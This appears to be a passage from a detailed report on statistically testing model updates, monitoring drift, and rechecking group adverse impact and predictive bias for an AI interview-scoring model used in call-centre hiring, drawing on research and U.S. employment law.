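Each yearly test has a 1 per cent chance of passing a version that has lost .10, so the total over five years is at most 5 per cent. A version as good as A would pass about 71 per cent of the time if its scores correlate .90 with A's, and 96 per cent of the time if they correlate .95. These figures assume that engineers don't exploit the results of earlier tests. To guard against that, the company would have to divide the 5 per cent among 31 possible tests, and a version as good as A would then pass less than half the time.

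The 150 people can't show that a version has lost only a little. When both versions have an r of about .30, the number of people needed for an equally good version to pass four times out of five, at the usual one-in-forty error rate, is roughly

n = 14 × (1 − ρ) / margin²,

where ρ is the correlation between the two versions' scores. With ρ = .90, a margin of .10 takes about 140 people, but a margin of .02 takes 3,500, or 23 years of hiring. Even a refit with ρ = .98 would need 700. They would also have to be people whom the company hired without using the scores.

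The margin of .10 is open to a serious objection because the company chose it to suit the data it had. The European Medicines Agency warns against such an "arbitrary achievable margin". Researchers who can't run a large enough trial should acknowledge that they can't show what they set out to show. Few managers would call a loss of .10, or about eleven good hires a year, negligible. The company should describe its yearly test as a check for large losses and not claim that the new version is as good as the old one.

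Comparing scores gives some protection against smaller losses. If a refit's scores correlate .98 with A's, r would be between about .26 and .32, on the same assumptions as in the earlier calculation for borrowing version A's study. But this protection can weaken over successive refits. If each of five refits correlates .98 with the one before, and the changes are unrelated, the fifth correlates only about .90 with A, and its r could be anywhere from .20 to .34. A sixth refit's correlation with A would fall below the limit in step 2, and the company would need a new validation to go further. In practice the refits may change less and less, because each adds only about 37 people to a growing set of data.

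After five years, the company will also need new people to test on. Hiring 15 people a year at random would provide only 75 by then. Another full year of hiring without the scores would provide 150, but could mean up to 33 fewer good hires if recruiters chose no better than chance. Sharing a test group with other employers that use the same product would probably be cheaper.

In most cases where the evidence is unclear, the company should keep the old version. Zhang and colleagues built this rule into their procedure. In an experiment on images of handwritten digits, it returned the old model in every run because there were too few test cases to approve a new one. The call centre should also keep the old version if the new one fails a test, if too many ratings are missing to run the test, or if the only reason for the update is a slight rise in r, since a rise of .02 could easily be chance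 at this sample size.

Keeping the old version is less clearly right when it has a known fault, such as errors in transcribing a regional accent. The company should release the fix for that fault separately from other changes, check that scores change mainly for the speakers the fault affects, and have recruiters listen to the answers of anyone whose result changes.

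## Monitoring a model between updates

Keeping the old version protects the call centre from a bad update but not from drift. The yearly test won't reveal drift either, because it reuses the 150 people from version A's study and gives the same result no matter how much the applicants or the job have changed since.

### Three kinds of drift

Each kind of drift preserves a different part of the relation between what an applicant submits and how well that person would do the job.

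In a covariate shift, the mix of applications, P(X), changes, but P(Y | X), the chance that a person with a given application does well, stays the same. Suppose the call centre advertises at a college and attracts hundreds of students who have never had a job. They score lower on average, but a student who scores 74 is as likely to do well as anyone who scored 74 last year. The company can see the drop in average score at once, without any ratings.

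In a label shift, the rate of good outcomes P(Y) changes, but good and poor candidates each answer as they did before. This could happen if a rival raises its pay and hires many of the best people. A good candidate here is one who would outperform last year's median applicant. About 10.8 per cent of good candidates and 4.2 per cent of the others pass version A, so 72 per cent of those who pass are good. If the share of good candidates falls from 50 to 30 per cent, 6.2 per cent of applicants pass instead of 7.5, and only 52 per cent of them are good. The company would see scores fall, but without ratings it couldn't tell whether more students or fewer good candidates had applied. A candidate who scored 74 would be as likely to be good as before if more students had applied, but less likely if the share of good candidates had fallen.

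In a concept shift, the relation P(Y | X) itself changes. If a chatbot takes over the simple billing questions, the same sort of people may apply and get the same scores, while the correlation r between scores and job performance falls from .30 to .10. The applications wouldn't show this change, so the company needs performance ratings or a manager's report that the chatbot has changed the job.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, doubt that the first two categories are much use for raising alarms, because real changes tend to mix them, nobody can verify the assumptions behind them, and many shifts do no harm. They prefer to classify a shift as harmful only if the model's errors increase by more than a tolerable amount. That is a sensible basis for an alarm, but the employer still needs to know the kind of drift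 to choose a remedy. It may need to change its advertisement if more students are applying, but it needs a new study if the job has changed.

### The population stability index

Banks have a similar problem, because they can't check a twelve-month forecast of who will default until the twelve months are over. In the meantime they compare current applicants with the people whose records they used to build the model, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, explain. The most widely used measure is the population stability index,

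PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a/e),

where e is the expected share of applicants in a score band, a is the actual share, and Σ adds up the bands. Suppose the call centre divides version A's original applicants into four equal bands, and a later quarter's applicants are spread differently.

| Score band | e | a | a − e | ln(a/e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | .25 | .15 | −.10 | −.511 | .051 |
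| Second | .25 | .20 | −.05 | −.223 | .011 |
| Third | .25 | .30 | .05 | .182 | .009 |
| Highest | .25 | .35 | .10 | .336 | .034 |
| PSI | | | | | .105 |

By custom, a PSI below .10 requires no action, a value from .10 to .25 calls for investigation, and a higher value may mean rebuilding the model. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces these thresholds to Lewis, who named the index in 1994. The thresholds are not tied to sample size or to any defined amount of change. Yurdakul (2018) had already objected in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* that people used them without considering the rates of false and missed alarms.

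When Potgieter and colleagues simulated samples of 50 people sorted into ten bands, PSI reached .25 in 24 per cent of samples even though the population had not changed. With 500 people and a true PSI of .10, it almost never reached .25. They count the second result as a failure too, which seems harsh, since under the customary rule a PSI of .10 only calls for a closer look.

A better threshold accounts for the number of applicants. If nothing has changed, PSI multiplied by the number of applicants roughly follows a chi-square distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of bands minus one. With 500 applicants and four bands, PSI would exceed .016 by chance 5% of the time, so a quarterly value of .105 is strong evidence of change. With the roughly 38 applicants in a single week, a value that high would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

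In very large samples, a standard test can detect changes too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues give an example with 100,000 customers in which men's share rises from 50 to 50.5 per cent and the test rejects stability. Potgieter and colleagues therefore test whether any band has moved by more than an amount chosen in advance. To explain the result to managers, du Pisanie and colleagues suggest taking the smaller of the old and new shares in each band and adding these up to measure the overlap. In a different example, the overlap is 85 per cent.

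Four equal bands are too coarse for an employer that hires only from the top. If the share of applicants scoring 70 or more doubled from 7.5 to 15 per cent, but a quarter of applicants still fell in the highest band, PSI could be zero while the number of offers doubled. It is easier to keep a separate count of the people who pass than to give them their own band, because in about one week in twenty nobody would pass and the formula would give an infinite value.

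Du Pisanie and colleagues warn that changes in different parts of an application can also cancel out in the final score. Applicants might sound more fluent but give vaguer examples, so the company should calculate PSI for each of the six ratings as well as for the final score.

Even when calculated well, PSI does not measure validity. Suppose another call centre closes, its agents apply, and the average score rises by six points, or 0.6 standard deviations. PSI would be about .30, well into the range said to require a new model, even though a score of 74 would still predict the same job performance and the company would be getting better applicants. In the chatbot example, PSI could stay near zero while r fell by two thirds.

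A high value may come from a vendor altering the transcription tool without notice rather than from a change in the applicants. Rescoring the reference set would show whether the tool had changed.

### Watching outcomes without constant false alarms

Once ratings arrive, the company can check the model's performance directly, but frequent checks raise the same problem as repeated tests of updates. Weekly tests at the 5 per cent level would have a 93 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing had changed. Sequential methods keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a set limit, however often the company checks.

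In Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, the company defines a loss, such as 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. It uses a sample of earlier cases to calculate an upper bound on the model's original error rate, then adds a tolerance, perhaps 5 percentage points, to get an alarm threshold. After each new outcome, it calculates a lower bound on the current error rate that is valid at every point in time, and raises an alarm if that bound exceeds the threshold.

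When Podkopaev and Ramdas tried this method on distorted images of handwritten digits, the only distortion that consistently did serious harm looked mild to people. How large a shift looks can therefore be a poor guide to how much harm it does. The method needs true outcomes, though they can arrive late and in batches. In most of their simulations, Podkopaev and Ramdas also used 1,000 earlier cases to bound the original error rate.

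The call centre has far fewer than 1,000 cases, but the method also works with a fixed limit. With version A, about 28 per cent of hires should perform worse than the median applicant, so the company could raise an alarm when the ratings show that the true figure is higher. If the scores lost all their predictive value, half of the hires would perform worse than that median, and an ideal sequential test with a false-alarm rate of at most 5 per cent would need about 28 ratings on average to detect the change. If r fell only to .20, the test would need about 240. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes the same general pattern of smaller losses taking longer to detect.

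The wait for ratings adds a year to these figures. After a total collapse, the company would take a little over two months to hire 28 people and would get the last of their ratings twelve months later. By then it would have hired almost 180 people with a useless score. For the smaller loss, the alarm would come after about two years and seven months.

The version in use when a problem began would have been replaced long before the problem was detected, so the monitoring test has to follow hires across versions. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow for conditions that keep changing by tracking the average error rate since monitoring began, as does a newer method, *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026). However, this average can stay low through a bad quarter that follows two good years.

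Starting a fresh test with every new rating avoids this, but weakens the guarantee. If each test has a 5 per cent limit, false alarms are guaranteed only to be at least 20 ratings apart on average. To raise that guaranteed average to 1,000 ratings, or nearly seven years of hiring, the company would have to lower each test's limit to 0.1 per cent.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a different approach, based on conformal martingales. The software measures the gap between each prediction and its outcome, then calculates what share of earlier gaps were at least as large. If nothing has changed, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An imaginary gambler starts with one pound and bets that the shares will be uneven. The company raises an alarm if the gambler ever reaches 100 pounds. If nothing has changed, the gambler can't make money on average, so the chance of a false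 alarm is at most 1 in 100.

An ordinary martingale of this kind also raises alarms about harmless changes in the applicant pool. WATCH reduces the problem by giving more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new ones. A second monitor tracks only the applications. If only the main monitor raises an alarm, the relation between applications and outcomes has probably changed. If both do, the new applicants may be too unlike the earlier ones for reweighting to work.

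Prinster and colleagues' main monitor needs outcomes for the cases it checks. They corrected their theory after publication. The false-alarm guarantee holds only if a new case doesn't depend on the order of earlier cases, though it may depend on which cases they were.

On three public datasets, WATCH detected harmful changes after about 115 to 190 cases on average, compared with 475 to 813 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's sequential test. The results aren't quite comparable, because WATCH responds to any change it can't adjust for, including one that makes predictions more accurate, while the other test responds only to increased errors. At 150 hires a year, even 115 cases would take nine months of hiring and another year of waiting. The real delay would probably be longer because interview scores predict performance so weakly.

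The second monitor has no such delay, because it needs no ratings. But like PSI, it can't detect a change in the job.

### Evidence from hospitals

Researchers have studied deployed models more thoroughly in medicine than in hiring. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds during the study, but none of the systems kept the performance it had shown in validation. Calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates, often drifted before the systems became detectably worse at ranking patients.

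Problems with the data gave earlier warning than outcomes did. Missing and late inputs were among the first signs of trouble, and changes in how staff produced the data were more closely associated with the decline than changes in the patients. Four systems in one organisation are a small sample, and an association doesn't establish the cause. Still, the result suggests that an employer should count failed transcriptions before calculating more elaborate measures such as PSI.

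*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* shows that a model's calibration can get much worse even when its ranking does not. The model predicted which emergency patients a hospital would admit. Its developers trained and tested it on data from 2016 and 2017, then ran it unchanged on data from 2018 to 2023. Its ranking of patients improved slightly, from .860 to .875 on a scale where .5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but its average daily error in the number of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42. Retraining every six months improved the ranking to .893, and retraining every three months did no better.

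A correlation also measures ranking, so r could stay the same even if a score of 70 no longer represented the old standard. The average rating of new hires is a useful additional check. If r fell from .30 to .20, the average performance of hires would drop by about 0.19 standard deviations. A one-sided comparison with the previous year's 150 hires would have about an even chance of detecting this drop. The correlation among hires would fall only from about .12 to .08, and the company would almost certainly miss that change. But average ratings also fall when supervisors become stricter, so a drop is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove drift.

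According to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, only 58.1 per cent of US hospitals in a national sample monitored AI after introducing it in 2024, and most of those lacked continuous drift detection. The FDA asked for public comment on monitoring on 30 September 2025, and was interested in practical ways of "identifying and managing performance drift" (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). Its topics included what should trigger a response and what the response should be (In Compliance Magazine, *FDA Looks for Real-World Performance Data on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). The FDA was still collecting ideas on these points, so employers have no settled medical standard to copy.

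### When the model's decisions change the outcomes

A model can also affect the outcomes that people later use to judge it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes two opposite ways this can happen.

In the first example, a model gives a group of patients with severe lung failure a 9 per cent chance of survival. The hospital doesn't offer a form of life support to anyone below 10 per cent, so more of these patients die. When engineers retrain the model on the new records, it puts the group's chance of survival at zero. In the second example, a model predicts that patients with sepsis will soon have a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Doctors treat them and prevent the fall, so the model appears to have overestimated the risk, and the apparent error grows as treatment improves.

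If team leaders in a call centre see the scores and give high scorers the best shifts and most of their attention, the high scorers may do better for that reason, and the model will look more valid than it is. If trainers instead give extra coaching to people who barely passed, the gap in performance will shrink and the model will look worse. Hiding the scores from everyone who manages or trains new agents prevents both problems. Hospitals rarely have this option, because doctors have to see a warning to act on it.

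An employer that wants to use scores to assign coaching needs to record who receives it. Monitoring only the people who received no coaching won't solve the problem. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) warns that monitoring only untreated patients can increase false alarms, partly because the model rated most of them low-risk. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) adds that ordinary accuracy measures are biased unless analysts allow for how likely each patient was to receive treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues consider randomised trials the best test but often impractical. The call centre could run a simple trial by choosing by lottery which of the lowest-scoring hires get the extra coaching.

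Rejections create another loop. If the model wrongly turns away a certain kind of applicant, retraining on hires may never correct it.

### Applicants who use AI

Applicants can change what a model measures even if the model and the job stay the same. The clearest evidence comes from Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs and send a written proposal with each bid. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They compared the periods before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In April 2023 the website introduced its own tool for writing proposals, and employers couldn't see who had used it.

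Galdin and Silbert had one language model, Llama 4 Maverick, score proposals from both periods on the same nine criteria. The five criteria about how well a proposal fitted the particular job counted double. Proposals copied almost word for word from a worker's earlier ones got no credit on those five. The method resembles using an unchanged hiring model to score two generations of applicants.

The average score rose from 5.16 to 7.50 out of 18, and proposals written with the website's tool averaged 11.88. Before ChatGPT, each extra point went with a 1.7 percentage-point higher chance that the person hired would finish the job with a five-star rating. The scores had never been strong predictors, with a correlation of only about .11 among the people hired. By the last four months of the study, each extra point went with a change of −0.01 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

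The standard deviation of the proposals' scores rose from 2.96 to 4.63, so a company that looked for spread might have thought the scores were more useful than before. But the reason the scores differed had changed. Before ChatGPT, people who spent longer on a proposal usually got a higher score, and their effort predicted good work. Among proposals written with the website's tool, those that took longer scored lower.

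Employers seem to have given proposals less weight after ChatGPT. Before it, a proposal one standard deviation better helped an applicant as much as bidding about $26 less. Afterward, it helped as much as bidding about $15 less. Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which proposals carried no information, and found that employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. These two percentages are estimates of what could happen, from an economic model fitted to the period before ChatGPT, and not observed changes in hiring.

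*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) used over 5 million proposals from the same website and a simpler measure of how closely each proposal's words matched the job. After the website launched its tool, the correlation between this match and hearing back from the employer fell by 52 per cent, and it fell even for proposals written without the tool. Employers put more weight on workers' reputation scores instead, and the correlation between those scores and hearing back rose by 22 per cent. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall rates of hiring or job completion.

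Human employers could switch to another source of information within months, but the call centre's formula keeps giving the same weight to a polished answer until somebody refits it, and the ratings needed to refit it are a year old. These studies looked at written proposals for one-off coding jobs, which are quite different from recorded interviews, so they don't show that interview scores have lost their value. But an applicant can read an AI-written answer aloud, and the call centre's model would score it as a good answer regardless of who wrote it.

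PSI would show a rise in scores but not the reason for it. A more direct check is to give new hires a simulated call on their first day, with a customer and a problem they haven't seen before. If they scored above 70 in the recorded interview but handle the call worse than earlier hires did, the interview is probably measuring less of their own ability than it used to. The company would know within weeks, without waiting for supervisors' ratings.

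### A schedule for the call centre

The schedule below uses three responses. During an investigation, the company keeps using the model while someone looks for the cause. During a suspension, it stops using the current version to make decisions, and can either return to an earlier version without the fault or have recruiters rate the recordings. Revalidation means a new validation study. The limits in the schedule suit 2,000 applicants a year and are suggestions, not a professional standard.

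| When | What to check | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | Missing ratings and failed transcriptions | Three or more among the week's 38 or so applications | Suspension until engineers fix the fault |
| Weekly | New scores for 20 interviews from the reference set | The average moves by more than 1.5 points | Suspension, because the software has changed |
| Weekly | Planned changes to agents' work or to recruitment | New kinds of calls, new tools or new advertisements | Investigation, then revalidation if the main duties change |
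| After every 200 applicants | The number who pass | Fewer than 6 or more than 25 | Investigation |
| Quarterly | PSI for the final score and each of the six ratings | Any value above .05 | Investigation |
| Quarterly | Recruiters' opinions of 30 randomly chosen rejected applicants | They would have passed clearly more than in earlier quarters | Investigation |
| Quarterly | New hires' results in the first-day simulated call | The average is half a standard deviation below the previous year's | Investigation, then revalidation if it happens again next quarter |
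| Quarterly | New twelve-month ratings, added to the sequential test | The test raises an alarm | Suspension and revalidation |
| Yearly | Average ratings of the year's hires | A drop of 0.2 standard deviations or more | Investigation |
| Yearly | Agents' current duties against the original job analysis | The main duties differ | Revalidation |

The limits on the first automatic checks keep false alarms rare. If an interview's score varies by 2 points between runs, the weekly reference check has about a 4 per cent chance of a false alarm in a year. The check on the number of people who pass has about a 6 per cent chance. With 500 applicants, a PSI of .05 would almost never occur by chance, and it corresponds to a rise of about 2.5 points in the average score. The company also has to check selection rates by group, and those checks need their own limits.

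The review of rejected applicants follows a suggestion in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that radiologists read a random sample of the scans an AI system has cleared. Recruiters' opinions can't replace measures of job performance, but recruiters can catch obvious failures, such as when the transcription tool garbled an applicant's answers.

Any investigation should start by rescoring the whole reference set. If the scores have changed, engineers should look for the fault in the software. If they haven't, the company should find out who is applying, how they prepare, and whether the job has changed.

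The right kind of revalidation depends on the answer. If the job has changed, a concurrent study of current agents is quickest. If the problem is applicants' use of AI, that study would be misleading because current agents have no reason to read out a prepared answer. The company would then need a predictive study of new applicants, with training results as an early criterion.

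## Rechecking group differences after each change

An update can change how often a model selects people from each group without changing how well its scores predict performance. Employers therefore have to recheck group differences separately, and the law limits what they may do about the results.

### Selection rates for each version

Suppose an employer scores 200 applicants with version A and another 200 with version B. Each set has 100 applicants from group X and 100 from group Y.

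| | Group X passes | Group Y passes | Ratio of Y's rate to X's | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 50 of 100 | 45 of 100 | .90 | 0.7 |
| Version B | 50 of 100 | 35 of 100 | .70 | 2.1 |
| Both together | 100 of 200 | 80 of 200 | .80 | 2.0 |

The combined ratio is exactly .80. Only lower ratios fail the four-fifths rule, so the combined results pass even though version B fails on its own. An employer could easily make the mistake of combining versions, because the Uniform Guidelines call for determining adverse impact once a year, and the call centre uses four versions in that time.

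The last column is a significance test, for which Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, give the usual formula:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)).

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group, and p is the overall selection rate. A z of 1.96 or more is significant at the 5 per cent level. The combined figures just reach that threshold, so an employer that ran this test as well as the four-fifths rule would have had a warning.

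Combining results from different versions can also create a gap that neither version has. Suppose 100 men and 50 women apply under version A, which passes half of each group, and 50 men and 100 women apply under a stricter version B, which passes a fifth of each group. Combined, 60 of 150 men (40%) and 45 of 150 women (30%) pass. The women's pass rate is .75 times the men's only because more of the women applied under the stricter version.

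Bommasani and colleagues found that combined figures hid large gaps at pymetrics, a company whose models recommended applicants based on how they played online games. Across about 4 million applications, the models recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants, a ratio of .90. But when they examined 772 positions separately, 136 (17.6 per cent) had a statistically significant ratio below .80 for Black applicants. They compared jobs rather than successive versions of a model, but an average across versions can hide a large gap in one version in the same way.

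After a correction for the number of tests, 82 positions, or 10.6 per cent, were still flagged. The correction was designed to keep false alarms to about 5 per cent of the positions flagged. If the call centre made five group comparisons for each of four versions, it could expect about one false alarm a year.

### Small numbers

The call centre hires about 37 people a quarter. With so few hires, one sex's hiring rate would fall below four-fifths of the other's in about half of all quarters by chance alone. If a group makes up 5 per cent of applicants, or 25 people a quarter, the company has about a one-in-seven chance of hiring none of them in a given quarter.

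The EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification* gives an example in which an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants. The Black hiring rate is .75 of the white rate, but if one of those jobs had gone to a Black applicant instead of a white one, the Black rate would have been higher. The agencies would not assume adverse impact from these numbers alone, but they would find it if the lower rate continued long enough to form a pattern.

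Significance tests have the opposite weakness, in that they often miss real differences when samples are small. If a version's true ratio were .70, a test on one quarter's hires would find a significant difference only about 20 per cent of the time. The EEOC document gives this problem as the reason the Guidelines rely mainly on the four-fifths rule.

Section 4D allows a longer period when numbers are small. At the call centre, that period would include several versions, but the company can combine their results without simply adding up the totals. For each version, it calculates how many women would have passed if both sexes had the same pass rate, and subtracts the number who did. It then adds up these shortfalls and tests the total, using the Mantel–Haenszel test. In the first example, 80 people from group Y passed when equal rates would have given 90, and z is again 2.0. In the example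 with the stricter version B, the total shortfall is zero, so the false gap disappears. The Mantel–Haenszel test shows whether the versions together disadvantaged a group, but it can still miss a bad version if a good one offsets it.

The company should judge a single update by scoring the same people with both versions, as it does when it compares how well they predict performance. In the table, the gap between the groups grew from 5 percentage points under version A to 15 under version B. If each version had scored different applicants, a change that large would occur by chance about 30 per cent of the time.

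The comparison becomes even more sensitive if the company uses everyone's scores instead of counting hires. At the call centre's cutoff, a gap of only about 0.12 standard deviations between men's and women's average scores lowers the ratio to .80. If the scores from two versions correlate at .90, rescoring one quarter's 500 applicants gives about an 84 per cent chance of detecting an update that opens such a gap. The company would need about four years of hiring figures to have a similar chance. The calculation assumes that the update shifts all women's scores by a similar amount, so the company should also compare pass rates at the cutoff.

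Employers can't recheck group differences unless they know which groups applicants belong to. Only 40 per cent of the pymetrics applicants reported their race, and those who did may differ from those who didn't. Under section 4D in the Code of Federal Regulations, if an employer fails to keep the required data and a group is underrepresented in the job, agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing records.

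### Predictive bias

Adverse impact is a difference in pass rates between groups. Predictive bias occurs when people with the same score perform differently on average depending on their group. For example, if women who score 74 later get better performance ratings than men who score 74, the model underpredicts women's performance.

Adverse impact and predictive bias can each occur without the other. If two groups differ in actual performance, a score that accurately reflects the difference will have adverse impact but no predictive bias, while a score on which both groups pass at the same rate may have predictive bias.

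Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning*, describe the standard test, which fits the equation

performance = b₀ + b₁ × score + b₂ × group + b₃ × score × group,

where group is 0 for men and 1 for women. If b₃ is not zero, performance rises faster with score in one group than in the other. If b₃ is zero but b₂ is not, one group performs better at every score. Past studies have more often found differences in b₂, and a single equation for everyone has typically overpredicted the performance of racial minorities. The test depends on fair ratings, however. If supervisors underrate a group, the model will seem to overpredict that group's performance.

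Predictive bias is much harder to recheck than adverse impact because checking it requires hires' twelve-month ratings. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in performance between men and women with the same score, with 80 per cent power, takes about 360 of each, or nearly five years of hiring. For a group that makes up a tenth of hires, it takes about 13 years. The Guidelines warn that a narrow range of scores within a group can produce misleading evidence of unfairness. They generally call for studies of predictive bias only from test developers and from employers with many people in the same job.

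An employer can still estimate how much an update changes predictive bias. If scores predict performance equally steeply in both groups, then

b₂ = gap in performance − b₁ × gap in scores.

Suppose men and women perform equally well, and version A gives them the same average score. Version B lowers women's scores by 0.2 standard deviations, and scores correlate .30 with performance within each sex. The ratio of women's hiring rate to men's falls to about .68. But women now outperform men with the same score by .30 × 0.2, or 0.06 standard deviations, and a study would need about 4,000 men and 4,000 women to detect that difference. An update can therefore seriously reduce a group's chances of being hired without causing any predictive bias that the company could measure. The company can estimate the 0.06 difference without new performance ratings, but it has to assume that B's scores predict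 performance as well as A's did.

### Looking for a version with less adverse impact

Under section 3B, whenever an employer needs a validity study, it should also investigate suitable alternatives with as little adverse impact as possible. In practice, each update reopens this search, because engineers are already comparing versions and may have built several alternatives.

Equally accurate candidate models may differ in their effects on groups, which computer scientists call model multiplicity. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* gives a simple case in which one model favours a group, while an equally accurate one selects both groups at similar rates. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that finding the least discriminatory model is difficult, but that with some effort a company can almost certainly find one less discriminatory than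 its current model.

*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule for stopping such a search, which sceptics say could go on forever. The developer first decides what another model costs to train and how much a reduction in the gap is worth, then keeps training models until, with high probability, one more would not be worth the cost. On credit and housing data, the expected gain per model fell to hundredths of a percentage point after about 60 models, and in several cases it was extremely small after fewer than ten. Hays and colleagues did not test hiring data, but their results suggest that a reasonable search need not be long.

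The call centre's quarterly refit offers few alternatives to compare, because a simple formula based on six ratings can't vary much. A change of base model offers more, because the company could test several. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), which concerns mortgage lending, also considers more than one type of model. As when choosing between prompts, the company should check the model it selects on applicants who weren't part of the comparison.

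Showing that an alternative is equally valid is hard. Suppose one alternative narrows the gap between men's and women's scores from 0.2 to 0.1 standard deviations but lowers r from .30 to .29. The ratio of hiring rates rises from about .68 to .83, and the company makes about one fewer good hire a year. Many employers would accept that trade-off. But with data from 150 people, the call centre can't reliably distinguish an r of .30 from .20, let alone from .29, so it would not know how much validity it had given up.

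A rejected applicant faces a harder task. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) describes it as showing, with limited resources and little information about the contested model, that a better alternative exists. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's view, the applicant also can't win if the cost or effectiveness of that alternative is "reasonably debatable". With only 150 ratings to compare, the alternative's effectiveness would nearly always be debatable.

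### How far machine learning can reduce adverse impact

Developers can also train a model to reduce group differences directly. A common method penalises the model during training if its selection rates differ too much between groups. This method uses each past employee's race or sex, but the finished model does not use this information about applicants.

Zhang and colleagues proved that, if an ordinary model doesn't already meet the target for selection rates, this method almost always creates predictive bias, even when the model's inputs are unbiased. The penalty pushes the model to infer each applicant's group from their answers. Suppose women at the call centre tend to score higher on the question about apologising to a customer. A model trained to pass more women could put extra weight on that question, even if it has little to do with performance. A woman who answers more like the typical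 man would then lose points. Zhang and colleagues warn that this can penalise highly qualified minority candidates.

Another team in the same article instead included more examples of high-performing minority employees in the training data. This reduced group differences only slightly and made the model slightly less accurate. The article concludes that machine learning is unlikely to resolve adverse impact but may help find small improvements.

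Pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it. In a study the company funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and found that they were constrained to avoid adverse impact. Yet 82 of the 772 positions had adverse impact on Black applicants after the correction. This may be because pymetrics trained its models on current employees and stored profiles, and the people who later applied differed from those groups.

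These findings are consistent with the research on model multiplicity. With unlimited data, each applicant would have one best prediction, and moving away from it to equalise selection rates would create bias. But many models fit about equally well when the data cover only 150 or even several thousand people, so an employer can choose among them without measurably losing accuracy. That choice can reduce group differences only as far as the models differ in their selection rates.

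### Adjusting scores by group

Section 2000e-2(l) of title 42 of the U.S. Code (2011) limits how an employer may act on a group difference. In hiring and promotion, it bans adjusting test scores, using different cutoffs or otherwise altering test results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The call centre can't add three points to every woman's score or pass women at 67 and men at 70. It may lower the cutoff for everyone if it can justify the new standard.

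If version B lowers women's scores more than men's, an engineer might equate men's and women's scores separately to restore each group's average under version A. This would look like routine recalibration, but it would break this rule because it adjusts scores by sex. The company has to use the same conversion for everyone.

The law is less clear about a model trained with a penalty for group differences. Such a model scores every applicant by the same formula. Zhang and colleagues compare this training with traditional test design, in which experts check a draft test's impact and then drop questions or change weights. A critic could reply that the developer chose the formula to alter results by race, and that the statute also bans altering them indirectly. The comparison seems stronger before any applicant has received a score that counts.

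### Changing a design and discarding results

That timing was important in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court (2009) considered New Haven's decision to discard the results of two promotion exams for firefighters. On the captain's exam, 64 per cent of white candidates passed, against 37.5 per cent of both Black and Hispanic candidates. On the lieutenant's exam, the pass rates were 58.1 per cent for white candidates, 31.6 per cent for Black candidates and 20 per cent for Hispanic candidates. On both exams, the Black and Hispanic pass rates were far below four-fifths of the white rate, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule.

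The Court held that discarding the results because of these figures was intentional discrimination. An employer may do this only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. Besides a large gap in pass rates, it needs strong evidence either that the exam was not job-related or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with less impact. New Haven had strong evidence of neither, and had never asked the exam's developer for the technical report on validity that their contract provided for.

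The Court distinguished this from planning a test. Before giving one, an employer may consider how to design it "to provide a fair opportunity for all individuals, regardless of their race". Once candidates have taken a test under known rules, they have a legitimate expectation that the employer won't judge them by race. Some of the New Haven firefighters had spent a good deal of time and money preparing.

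For a model that changes every quarter, designing a version ends when that version starts to decide real applications. If the call centre tests version B on last year's applicants, whose results won't change, it is still designing. If it uses B in April, sees that few women have passed, and rescores everyone with A for that reason, it is discarding results. Going back to A for future applicants is somewhere in between, because nobody loses a result already earned but the company is still acting because of group outcomes.

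The reason for a change matters as much as its timing. If the new transcription tool garbled the answers of people with one accent, the company can rescore everyone, whichever group benefits, because the scores were wrong.

### Two readings of a choice between versions

On one reading of *Ricci*, every update is a new design stage, and the employer may choose the version with the least adverse impact among those that predict equally well. Title VII supports this, because an employer can be liable for refusing such an alternative. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), by former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows, defends disparate-impact law as one of the few existing ways to hold automated hiring systems to account, though it does not discuss updates.

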